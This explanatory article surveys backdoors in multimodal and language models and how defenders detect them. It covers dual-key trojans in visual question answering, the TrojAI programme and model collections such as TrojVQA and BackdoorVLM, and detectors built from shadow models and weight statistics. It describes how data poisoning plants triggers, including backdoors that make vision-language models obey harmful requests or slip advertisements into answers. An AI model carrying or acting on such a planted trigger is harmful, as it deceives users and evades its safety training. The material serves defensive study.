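# Detecting and removing backdoors in multimodal models with collections of clean and trojaned models

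## What is a backdoor in a multimodal model, and what can a defender inspect?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. Multimodal models take in more than one kind of data, usually images and text, so an attacker has more than one place to put the trigger. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) built an early example in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. Their model answers written questions about pictures with about the same accuracy as an untampered model of the same design. It still answers normally when the picture has a small square patch in the middle, and nearly always does when the question starts with the word "consider". When the patch and the word appear together, it answers "wallet" to any question about any picture.

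The target output is the answer, label or internal representation that the attacker makes the model give when the trigger is present, which here is "wallet". A trojaned model contains a deliberately planted backdoor, and a clean model contains none. Walmer and colleagues call their design a dual-key backdoor because it needs one trigger in the image and another in the text. They require both for stealth, since a user is far less likely to include two triggers by accident than one, and so less likely to notice something odd. They also excluded the 100 most common first words of questions from the pool of trigger words.

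The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. Walmer and colleagues count a "wallet" only if none of the ten people who annotated the question gave that answer, so pictures of real wallets do not inflate the figure. They tampered with 1% of the training examples. With their best patch, a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side, eight models averaged a success rate of 98.3%. The word alone set off the backdoor on 1.1% of questions and the patch alone on fewer than 0.3%. (Getting a model to wait for both keys takes a special mix of training examples.)

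A trigger is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, which is an input change that an attacker finds after training and that makes an untampered model err. The two can look identical from outside, but a trigger works because someone planted a backdoor during training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes false alarms from this confusion as a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained network that keeps getting one category wrong can also be mistaken for a trojaned one, and some clean models have trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, known as natural backdoors.

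### Why ordinary tests miss it

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set two requirements for a working backdoor. The attack success rate must be high, and the trojaned model's accuracy on clean test data must be roughly equal to that of a clean model. The second requirement turns out to be cheap. When the attacker works only by poisoning the data, training minimises one total:

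total loss = (sum of errors on clean examples) + (sum of errors on poisoned examples)

The trigger does not occur in the clean examples, so reducing one sum hardly raises the other, and a large network can make both small. In the 2017 experiment that started the field, the attackers stamped a pixel pattern on a tenth of the training images of handwritten digits. Guo, Tondi and Barni report that the attack then worked more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on untouched digits fell by 0.17%. With question answering models, Walmer and colleagues raised the poisoned share to 10% and their optimised patches lowered clean accuracy by only 0.12%, too little for anyone to reject a model.

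There are too many possible triggers for a tester to try them all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, put the number of possible text triggers at Vᵏ, where V is the size of the model's vocabulary and k is the length of the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, there are 2.5 billion possible triggers two entries long. To activate a dual-key backdoor, the tester would also need to have the right patch in the image at the same time.

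### What the defender has and lacks

Most of this work assumes a supply chain in which a user obtains a model's finished weights (the numbers that training produced) from a party they have no strong reason to trust. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EntropyScan* that people now download models combining vision and language from third parties and adapt them to driving or medical diagnosis. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because, according to Reese and colleagues, organisations that buy or download a model often can see little or none of its training data.

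The attacker may be the trainer, who controls everything, or someone who only slipped poisoned examples into data that an honest trainer collected. When Walmer and colleagues poisoned just 0.1% of the examples, their optimised patch still reached an average success rate of 91.1%. With either kind of attacker, the user receives a file of weights that passes its accuracy tests.

Backdoor attacks seem to be rare or nonexistent outside the laboratory so far. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild. The TrojAI teams ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. The malicious models that people have found there carried harmful code, which is a different and more conventional threat. Nearly all the evidence on backdoor detection therefore concerns backdoors that researchers planted.

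Defenders usually assume that they can read the weights and internal activations of the suspect model, which is known as white-box access, and that they hold a few clean examples. They do not know the trigger, the target output or the poisoned data, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Beyond this core the assumptions vary, and the variations matter when comparing results:

- Wang and colleagues assume the defender does not even know what task the model will serve.
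- Ge and colleagues give the defender a reference model, the original developer's official release with the same architecture.
- Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, do without a reference model but let the defender change how the suspect model picks its words, and use 100 clean images as probes.
- Walmer and colleagues assume that one component, the object detector that processes the image, comes from a trusted source and that nobody can alter it.

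The last of these assumptions is restrictive, because tests that rely on it provide no evidence that a defence works on a poisoned object detector.

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned examples and remove them before training. Someone running a deployed model can screen each input for a trigger. The remaining option is model-level detection, which means deciding whether the finished model is trojaned before anyone relies on it. Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) note in *TIJO* that the online setting, where inputs are screened, is easier. During an attack, the input contains the trigger. One screening method rewords the prompt and treats an unchanged answer as suspicious. Guo and colleagues object that such a test needs a triggered input, which the recipient of an unknown model does not have. Screening also has to run quickly on every query. A model-level detector runs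 only once, but it has to find traces of a behaviour that may never occur during the inspection.

### Three kinds of model

What counts as a trace depends on how the model works. Three designs recur in this literature.

The oldest of them is the question answering model fed by a frozen object detector, which Sur and colleagues describe in two steps. First, the detector, which is already trained and stays unchanged, finds objects in the picture and turns each into a list of numbers. Walmer and colleagues use 36 boxes per image. A second network then combines those numbers with the question and picks an answer from a fixed list. The backdoor is in this second network, which receives the detector's output instead of pixels. This makes the attack harder, because the detector may distort or ignore the attacker's patch. With plain single-colour patches, the trigger word alone activated the backdoor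 on almost 30% of questions, because the network had learned the word and largely missed the patch. Walmer and colleagues addressed this by optimising patches to make the detector report a chosen object and attribute, such as purple flowers for their best patch.

CLIP, from OpenAI, gave its name to the second design, a pair of encoders. One encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and the other does the same for text. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together. The pair can then search for pictures by description or sort images into categories it never trained on, and the encoders also serve as parts of image generators and larger models. A CLIP-style encoder has no list of answers, so the target output is itself an embedding. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text encoder that always produces the embedding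 of "cat" when the trigger is present. In their formulation the attacker minimises

1 − S(f\*(triggered text), f(target))

where f is the original encoder, f\* the trojaned one and S a measure of similarity such as the cosine. A second term keeps ordinary text close to its old embedding, which is the two-part bargain from the digit experiment again. Whoever builds on the encoder gets the backdoor along with it.

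The third design is a language model that takes images as input, usually called a vision-language model. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient to run, describes most current large ones as a chain of vision encoder, projector and language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) explains the steps most clearly. The encoder E cuts an image x into patches and produces an embedding for each. The projector P, a small network, converts each embedding into the format that the language model uses for tokens, its units of text. The language model then processes P(E(x)) alongside the question as if the patches were words, and writes its reply one token at a time.

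A backdoor in a model that writes free text can make it produce any text. The attacker might swap one word for another, so that the model reports a dog that is not there, or might make it write something harmful that its safety training would normally prevent. Ge and colleagues note that the attacker can target either the vision encoder or the language model. The open-ended output is the bigger problem for the defender. If a question answering model has a fixed list of answers, the defender can check whether some trigger forces each one, but free text has too many possible outputs to list.

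### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector examines ten models, five trojaned and five clean, and gives each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The trojaned models score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the clean ones score 0.70, 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If the defender flags every model that scores above 0.5, they catch four trojaned models and wrongly flag two clean ones. The standard measures, as defined in Google's machine-learning course, then have the following values.

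| Measure | Meaning | Flag above 0.5 | Flag above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged models that are trojaned | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Recall (true positive rate) | share of trojaned models that the detector flags | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | share of clean models that the detector flags | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0/5 = 0.00 |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 | 0.75 |

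All four depend on the threshold the defender chooses, but the AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Google's *Classification* page explains that the area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example, here a trojaned model, above a random negative one. Five trojaned and five clean models make 25 pairs. The trojaned model has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

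TrojAI adopted AUC after problems with cross-entropy, which it had first used as the main measure for ranking detectors. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1, although the goal was to tell trojaned models from clean ones.

A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor threshold. Precision depends on the proportion of models that are trojaned. About half of the models that TrojAI built were trojaned, as in the example above. If the detector were used at the 0.5 threshold on a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of them trojaned, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag 8 trojaned models and 396 clean ones. Its precision would drop from 0.67 to about 0.02. The false positive rate is probably the first number to check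 when scanning public downloads.

### Labelled models as data

All of these scores require models known to be clean or trojaned. Real trojaned models are hard to find, so researchers train many models, plant backdoors in some, and label each one clean or trojaned. The result is a model collection, sometimes called a model zoo, in which each data point is an entire neural network. Walmer and colleagues released one called TrojVQA, which contains 840 question answering models.

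A collection of models can be used to build detectors or to test them, and TrojAI used separate sets for each. It published one set with labels for building detectors and kept a second on a government server for testing them. Teams could resubmit about every twelve hours and might gradually tune their detectors to the hidden test models, so TrojAI also withheld a third set to check for this.

In the building phase, the labelled models serve as training examples, as labelled photographs do for an image classifier. Sur and colleagues search each model for a trigger, measure how well the search succeeded, and train a small classifier on those measurements. This is a meta-classifier, meaning a classifier that takes a model or measurements of it and returns clean or trojaned. Shadow models are the models a defender trains as examples for the meta-classifier.

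Detectors without a learned classifier also depend on labelled models, though less obviously. Guo and colleagues compute their score from a formula, but they set the threshold using a model they know to be backdoored. Ge and colleagues measure only the first layer of the language model, which they chose after seeing that trojaned and clean models differed most there. Both detectors therefore depend partly on the particular attacks their designers had available.

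## How are collections of clean and trojaned models made?

To build a labelled collection, researchers train many models, some on a clean training set and others on poisoned copies of it. They poison a copy by adding a trigger to a small share of the examples and replacing the correct answers on those examples with the target output. Each model requires a full training run, so these collections contain hundreds or thousands of models, whereas an image dataset might contain millions of pictures.

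### TrojAI's model sets

TrojAI has probably produced more of these models than any other project. It was sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme was first announced in February 2019 and work started in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. Testing partners, mainly the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built the models and ran the evaluations. The work was done in rounds, each with its own set of models and a public leaderboard that outside teams could also enter.

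| Kind of model | Sets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for one task, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 |

There are few large language models (up to 9 billion parameters) because each is expensive to make. None of the 27 sets contains models that take both an image and text as input.

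The triggers became more varied over the rounds. In the first rounds, the builders pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later they made triggers that worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image, or in one colour. They also applied Instagram-style colour filters to the whole image, which caused trouble for detectors designed to find a small patch. Because a model could learn to react to any polygon, the builders often put polygons on images where they should have no effect and left the labels correct, a kind of counter-example that multimodal backdoors also need.

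### Teaching a model to wait for both triggers

Walmer and colleagues used TrojAI funding to make TrojVQA, the first collection of clean and trojaned multimodal models. Two-fifths of its trojaned models have dual-key backdoors, which turned out to be hard to plant.

If every poisoned example contains both the patch and the trigger word, either one is enough to predict the target output, so training doesn't push the model to learn the combination. The model learns whichever is easier. This is nearly always the word, because a word is a discrete token that reaches the network in the same form every time, while the patch reaches it only through the object detector.

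Walmer and colleagues therefore divided the poisoned data into three equal parts. The first part has both triggers and the target output. The second has only the patch, the third has only the word, and both keep the correct answer. With 1% of the training data poisoned, about one example in 300 has a false answer. They also trained models without the second and third parts, so that the whole 1% had both triggers and the target output. The table gives the share of questions on which the backdoor activated.

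| Patch | Counter-examples | Both triggers | Word only | Patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid magenta | yes | 78.5% | 22.7% | 0.05% |
| Solid magenta | no | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Best optimised | yes | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Best optimised | no | 99.99% | 98.2% | 0.02% |

The models trained without counter-examples have an ordinary text backdoor and ignore the patch, but they look better than the others when tested only on inputs with both triggers. Labeling a model "dual-key" therefore requires testing it with each trigger alone as well.

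The imbalance between text and images also appears in newer models. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of 12 attacks on two open vision-language models, reports that when an attack uses both kinds of trigger, the text usually overwhelms the image.

### What gets through the object detector

Counter-examples only partly solved the problem for the magenta patch, and the word alone still activated the backdoor on more than a fifth of questions. This happens because the detector is frozen and never learns to detect the patch. If none of the detector's boxes captures the patch, the second network, which combines image and question, gets no information about it.

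Walmer and colleagues examined the detector's output around different patches. Solid squares often produced no new box. When they did produce one, its label varied. The detector sometimes labeled the blue square as a blue sign and the magenta one as a lit screen. The second network therefore received the image trigger inconsistently, while the trigger word was always present.

The best of the five solid colours tested had an average success rate of 80.1%. Small photographs of real objects, cropped and pasted in, did very poorly, often worse than solid colours. The five patches optimised to make the detector report a particular object all averaged 89% or more, and in those tests the word alone succeeded 11% of the time or less.

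A patch that works well against a frozen detector has to change the detector's output strongly and consistently, which gives a defender something definite to search for.

### What TrojVQA contains

The collection has 840 models: 240 clean, 240 with dual-key backdoors and 360 with ordinary single-key ones.

| Group | Models | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 240 | n/a |
| Dual-key, solid patch and word | 120 | 77.2% |
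| Dual-key, optimised patch and word | 120 | 91.8% |
| Single-key, solid patch | 120 | 58.6% |
| Single-key, optimised patch | 120 | 89.0% |
| Single-key, word | 120 | 100% |

Walmer and colleagues used ten question answering architectures, with 23 million to 210 million parameters, and four object detectors. Their collection has six clean and six dual-key models for each of the 40 combinations. The study and the collection together took over 4,000 GPU-hours.

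Walmer and colleagues trained the 240 dual-key models on only 24 poisoned datasets, 12 with solid patches and 12 with optimised ones. They trained all ten architectures on each dataset, so each group of ten models shares the same patch, trigger word and target output. A backdoor detector that handles all 240 models has therefore handled only 24 different attacks. Sharing datasets probably saved a lot of computing, because the object detector's output for each dataset can be stored once and reused for every architecture.

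The sharing also affects how to divide the collection into parts for building and testing detectors. Walmer's *Dual-Key_Backdoor_Attacks / manage_models.py* keeps all the trojaned models from one poisoned dataset in the same part. For the clean and dual-key models, the building part has 320 models and 16 poisoned datasets, and the testing part has 160 models and the other 8 datasets. The script also gives the test models neutral names and supplies only clean sample questions with them, which is about what a real defender would have.

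For each detector, Walmer and colleagues made ten optimised patches, tried each one on eight small models and kept the best three. They chose the solid colours, trigger words and target outputs at random, with some exclusions. According to the project's documentation, *Trojan VQA*, they replaced the word "footrail" with "ladder" because one architecture's vocabulary lacked it. The optimised half therefore represents a careful attacker and the solid half a rather careless one, so the attacks are not a random sample of what an attacker might do.

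### Matching the clean models

A clean model in a collection should differ from its trojaned counterpart only in lacking the backdoor. If the two groups also differ in architecture, training data or accuracy, a backdoor detector can score well by detecting that difference and will then fail on models from other sources. TrojVQA's clean models match the trojaned ones in architecture and object detector.

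*BackdoorVLM* shows how a mismatch between clean and backdoored models can arise. Its backdoored models are versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples plus some poisoned ones. On CIDEr, which measures how closely a model's captions resemble captions written by people, the clean Qwen model scores 37.6, while the backdoored versions all score between 136 and 139. A backdoor would not improve captions that much, so the clean model is probably the developer's original, without the extra training on captions.

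This does little harm in a benchmark that measures attacks. But a detector built on these models might learn to recognise caption training, and would then flag every model fine-tuned on clean data. Proper controls would be several models fine-tuned with different random seeds on the same 20,000 examples, without the poisoned ones.

TrojAI's builders also tried to make all their models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors would not mistake a clean model's ordinary errors for signs of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues admit that this only partly worked.

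### Varying the attack

If a collection has only one kind of trigger, a detector can score well just by recognising that trigger. To avoid this, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) used 47 trigger patterns as well as colour filters to build Odysseus, the set of 3,460 image classifiers described in *Odyssey*. About half of the classifiers are clean. They placed the patterns at random positions, because a model trained with the trigger always in one place may memorise the place instead of the pattern.

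The triggers also vary in which wrong labels they produce. In some models, every triggered image gets the same label; in others, each true class has its own wrong label; and a third group mixes the two. An earlier public collection, made for the detector Universal Litmus Patterns, had about as many models (3,600) but only one architecture and one kind of label change.

TrojVQA is narrow by this standard. The patch is always in the centre of the image and a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side, the trigger word always comes first in the question, and each backdoor has one fixed answer. Walmer and colleagues tested randomly placed patches only in a separate experiment, where they worked nearly as well as centred ones.

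The way builders plant a trigger can also leave a clue that a careful attacker would not leave. In TrojAI's first round on large language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the fine-tuning data that the trojaned model completed it whenever a prompt ended in "mercury", so a defender could find the trigger by letting the model generate text. For later models, the builders still used a fixed word or phrase as the trigger, but the target output was a change in behaviour instead of a fixed reply. One model, for instance, answers the question correctly and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product.

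### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

The builder of a collection can train every model from random starting weights or fine-tune copies of one existing model. Reese and colleagues found that this choice changes which detectors do well. Models trained from scratch end up with very different weights even when they do the same job, so a backdoor's effect on the weights is hard to pick out. Fine-tuned copies stay close to the original model. A defender who has the original can subtract its weights and examine the difference, which makes detection much easier for methods that analyse weights. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that forces one output, did relatively better on models trained from scratch.

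TrojAI's builders trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to make the problem harder. They fine-tuned all the large language models because training even the smaller ones from scratch would have cost too much. Anyone building a collection of modern vision-language models faces the same constraint. Fine-tuning is also a realistic attack, since someone can download a popular model, plant a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. A defender would then often have the original for comparison, unless the attacker hides which model they started from.

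### Checking that the backdoor works

A model is usually labeled "trojaned" because its builders poisoned its training data, whether or not it learned the backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM*, one attack poisoned about 1% of the data to make LLaVA refuse to answer when an image contained a plain patch, and it had a success rate of 0.0%. On the same task, a pattern blended into the whole image reached 97.3%. If a collection included the first model as trojaned, any detector that correctly found no backdoor in it would be scored as wrong.

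TrojVQA contains some doubtful cases of this kind. The models with only a solid patch as trigger have an average success rate of 58.6%, with a wide spread. Weak backdoors also seem harder to detect from a model's weights. A simple test that Walmer and colleagues ran on the weights did better on the groups of models with higher success rates.

One remedy is to discard models that miss a standard. Edraki and colleagues rejected a trojaned model if its accuracy on clean images was not close to that of a clean model, giving a gap of two percentage points as an example. TrojAI set minimum levels for accuracy and attack success. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 models left over from the programme, more than it released in its rounds, although many were simply surplus. The Department of Commerce warns in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* catalogue that these leftover models may be poorly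 trained and unfit for their purpose.

Discarding weak models also has a drawback. A real attacker may settle for a backdoor that works half the time, and users can't learn whether a detector would catch it by testing only on strong backdoors. It seems better to keep the weaker models and publish each one's measured success rate, so users can set their own cut-off.

### What is available now

The TrojAI sets are public. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which used them as a benchmark, describes each round as having training, test and holdout models, all available through the TrojAI site with a few clean examples per model. NIST has a download link for one formerly hidden test set of 360 text-only question answering models.

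It is less clear whether the TrojVQA models, which take up about 777 gigabytes, can be downloaded. Walmer and colleagues announced their release with the paper, and Sur and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same people, used them in 2023. But the copy of the documentation on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, says "coming soon" where the download address should be. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the code repository was still online in March 2025 but had last changed in June 2022. The code includes the settings for every experiment and the finished patches, so the models can be rebuilt, though this would take roughly 4,000 GPU-hours on the graphics cards of the time.

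*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a newer project with a broader scope, provides a toolkit that poisons data and trains backdoored models for three types of data and 11 datasets. Users train their own models with it, so two groups will have the same test set only if they share those models.

*BackdoorVLM* is closer to a successor to TrojVQA for models that write free text. Its attacks are meant to make a model do one of five things: refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to a normal answer, obey harmful requests, swap one concept for another, or describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the one supplied. Its developers promised to release the backdoored models along with the code and training data. But it has only two base models and no matched clean ones, so anyone who wanted to train a detector on it would first have to add more models.

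Defence papers may still choose their own test attacks. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses four established image triggers and two attacks designed for models that generate text. In its version of one of these two, VLOOD, the trigger is a patch and the target output replaces the model's normal response. Two papers that both list VLOOD may therefore have tested against different backdoors.

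## Can a classifier recognise a trojaned model from its weights or its answers?

A classifier takes a fixed-length list of numbers, so the designer of a meta-classifier has to decide how to turn a whole model into such a list. One option is to send every model the same inputs and record its answers. The other is to measure the weights without running the model.

Classifiers have worked very well on small single-task models, whether they use the weights or the answers. There is much less evidence on multimodal models. In TrojVQA, a simple test of the weights did little better than guessing, but it did not examine most of each model.

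### Learning which inputs to send

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an influential version of the first approach, called Meta Neural Trojan Detection. It is designed for a defender who can only send inputs to the suspect model and read the probability it gives to each class. The defender also needs a little clean data for the same task. In the experiments, this was 2% of the original training set, while the attacker had 50%.

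The defender first trains shadow models, 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned. Since the real trigger is unknown, each trojaned shadow model gets a backdoor drawn at random from a broad family. The triggered version of an input x is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger pattern, and α sets how much of the original shows through. A small mask with α = 0 pastes a patch onto the input, while a mask covering the whole input with α around 0.9 adds a faint overlay. Xu and colleagues drew the mask, pattern, transparency and target label at random for each model, and poisoned between 5% and 50% of its training examples.

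The shadow models can be quite bad at their task, because they only have to show how a backdoor changes a model's answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the clean shadow models were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

Next, the defender sends each shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries, and joins the answers end to end. With ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per model. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, turns them into a suspicion score.

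Random queries are not very informative, because a trojaned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore optimised the queries and the meta-classifier together:

minimise over X and θ: Σᵢ L( META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ )

X is the set of queries, Rᵢ(X) the joined answers of shadow model i, and θ the parameters of the meta-classifier META. The label bᵢ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and L measures the classification error. Every step from query to score is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the pixels of the queries as well as θ. The queries start as random noise and need not resemble real pictures. The gradients pass only through the defender's shadow models, so the suspect model just has to answer ten queries.

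The table gives the AUC on models whose backdoors came from roughly the same family as the shadow models' backdoors.

| Task | Small inserted trigger | Trigger blended over the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household or business, from electricity use | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | n/a |

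The average was 0.97, which was a striking result in 2019. Xu and colleagues adapted four earlier defences to the same tasks, and each of them came close to guessing on at least one. (Three of the four were not designed to judge whole models, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.)

Without optimised queries, the AUC fell by as much as 30 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier only on clean models, so that it flagged any unfamiliar model, it was almost perfect on the electricity data but worse than guessing on the film reviews. The trojaned shadow models are therefore worth training, at least for this design.

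Universal Litmus Patterns, which Kolouri and colleagues published in 2020, uses nearly the same method, optimising a few input images together with a classifier that takes the model's outputs. The main difference is that Xu and colleagues chose a wide range of backdoors for their training models. Their detector also worked on several attacks outside that range, though an attacker who knew its queries could evade it.

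### What this would take for a multimodal model

Xu and colleagues did not test any model that takes images and text together. Text is an obstacle because words are discrete, so gradient descent cannot change a word by small steps. For the film reviews, they optimised numerical word embeddings and fed those in directly, which requires access to the model's embedding layer. A defender could do the same with a question answering model, and could optimise the object detector's output instead of the pixels.

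Training time is the larger obstacle. One shadow model for handwritten digits took 12 seconds to train, so all 4,096 took about 14 hours. Checking a suspect model then took under 3 milliseconds. Walmer and colleagues needed roughly four GPU-hours for each question answering model. At that rate, 4,096 shadow models would need about 16,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two years on a single card. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models already gave good results on two image tasks. Training that many question answering models would take about 1,000 GPU-hours and would still produce a detector for only one task.

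Ten queries may also fail to expose a dual-key backdoor. The method relies on a backdoor changing the model's answers even when the input lacks the exact trigger. Counter-examples in the training data teach a dual-key model to answer normally when only one key is present, so the queries probably have less to detect.

### Measuring the weights

Analysing weights avoids the problem of choosing inputs, and the same code can run on an image classifier or a malware detector. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average size of the weights was distributed almost identically in clean and trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI, and that using it to separate them worked no better than chance. A model can therefore react strongly to a tiny trigger without having unusually large weights.

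But a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classified 64% of unseen models correctly when given the size of each layer's weights separately. The weights did contain a trace of the backdoor, and a classifier can learn it from labelled models even though nobody had a good theory to explain it.

Reese and colleagues describe three ways TrojAI teams used classifiers to recognise trojaned models. The simplest is to compute many statistics for each layer, or for each channel within a layer, and give them to a random forest or a similar classifier. These statistics are the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights, how lopsided their distribution is, and the singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

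An advantage of summaries such as the maximum or mean of a layer's weights is that they don't depend on the order of its neurons, which is arbitrary. If someone swaps two hidden neurons along with all their connections, the weights move to different places in the file, but the network computes the same function. Two models trained from different random starts will have arranged their neurons differently, so the 5,000th weight in one doesn't correspond to the 5,000th weight in the other.

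A team at SRI International wanted to learn features from the weights instead of choosing statistics by hand, while still ignoring the order. They worked out which functions give the same result however the inputs are arranged. A general function of three inputs, up to squared terms, has 13 coefficients. If reordering the inputs must never change the result, only four remain free:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

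The rows and columns of a weight matrix can each be reordered, so the permitted terms are more complicated sums of products, but the principle is the same. The team built neural networks from these terms. In most rounds, they fed the networks a 100-bin histogram of each layer's weights and singular values. For one set of small malware detectors, they could use the raw weights, and the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.80. They could not do this for larger models, because processing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card.

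Huster and colleagues' own method is the most direct. They treat each individual weight as a feature and fit a linear classifier:

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

T is the list of the model's weights, and the classifier learns w and b. Models can have hundreds of millions of weights, so Huster and colleagues first select the 25 layers or other blocks of weights that best separate the labelled models. They then compute the AUC of each weight in these blocks, used alone, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.

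| TrojAI round | Kind of model | Weight statistics | Order-ignoring network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classifiers | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 12 | Malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| 13 | Object detectors | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning agents | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Text question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
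| 16 | Reinforcement learning agents | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| 17 | Malware detectors | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detectors | 0.72 | – | – |

The figures are AUCs, and a dash marks a combination without a reported result. The linear classifier matched or beat the specialised competitors in several rounds. It failed in round 13, where the hidden test models had different triggers from the training models.

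### Lining up the models

A linear classifier on individual weights usually worked for Huster and colleagues, even though the arbitrary order of neurons should defeat it. It worked because the models in most of the TrojAI rounds they used were fine-tuned copies of an original model, and fine-tuning leaves the neurons roughly where they were. They also subtracted the original's weights from each copy's and rescaled the difference. The subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15.

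For models trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights within each layer from smallest to largest before comparing them. On four sets of image classifiers from a 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUC for three (from 0.54 to 0.87, 0.71 to 1.00 and 0.44 to 0.90) and left the fourth at 1.00. On the fine-tuned image classifiers of round 11, sorting made detection worse, lowering the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80, because it discards each weight's position in the layer.

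Walmer and colleagues trained the question answering networks in TrojVQA from random starting weights, so a detector would have to sort the weights or summarise them in some other way that ignores their order. For fine-tuned vision-language models, it is better to subtract the weights of the original pretrained model.

### Why large models are harder

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and gets much worse on large ones. They suggest that a large network has spare capacity, so an attacker can spread the backdoor over many weights and change each only slightly, whereas a small network needs bigger changes that stand out. In one of their experiments with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy was lower for larger models.

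Huster and colleagues saw something similar in round 9, which consisted of language models. On question answering, their detector did better on the smaller DistilBERT and Electra models than on RoBERTa.

The other explanation is statistical, and it may matter just as much. Among 100 million weights, many will separate 50 labelled models fairly well by chance, and the classifier cannot tell these from the weights that the backdoor changed. More labelled models would help, but large models take a lot of compute to train. The linear method generally needs about 50 training models per architecture. In round 9 it had about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of its classifiers did poorly. Reese and colleagues warn that their experiment does not separate the two explanations, because bigger models also produced more features and architectures differ in ways besides size.

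### The test on TrojVQA

Walmer and colleagues tried weight analysis on their own collection. They made a 50-bin histogram of the final-layer weights of each question answering model, then trained seven simple classifiers on the histograms, including logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines. They did this separately for each type of trigger, with 120 trojaned and 120 clean models each time.

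They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the models into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They also used a fixed split in which the test models had triggers absent from training. In both cases they reported the result of the best of the seven classifiers.

| Trigger | Mean AUC, five-fold | AUC, new triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-key, solid patch and word | 0.54 | 0.55 |
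| Dual-key, optimised patch and word | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Solid patch only | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Optimised patch only | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Word only | 0.61 | 0.59 |

These results are too poor for a defender to use the detector, and if anything they overstate its performance. Picking the best of seven classifiers after seeing the scores will usually give a score a little above 0.5 even when the features are useless. The random folds also let models from the same poisoned dataset appear in both the training and test sets.

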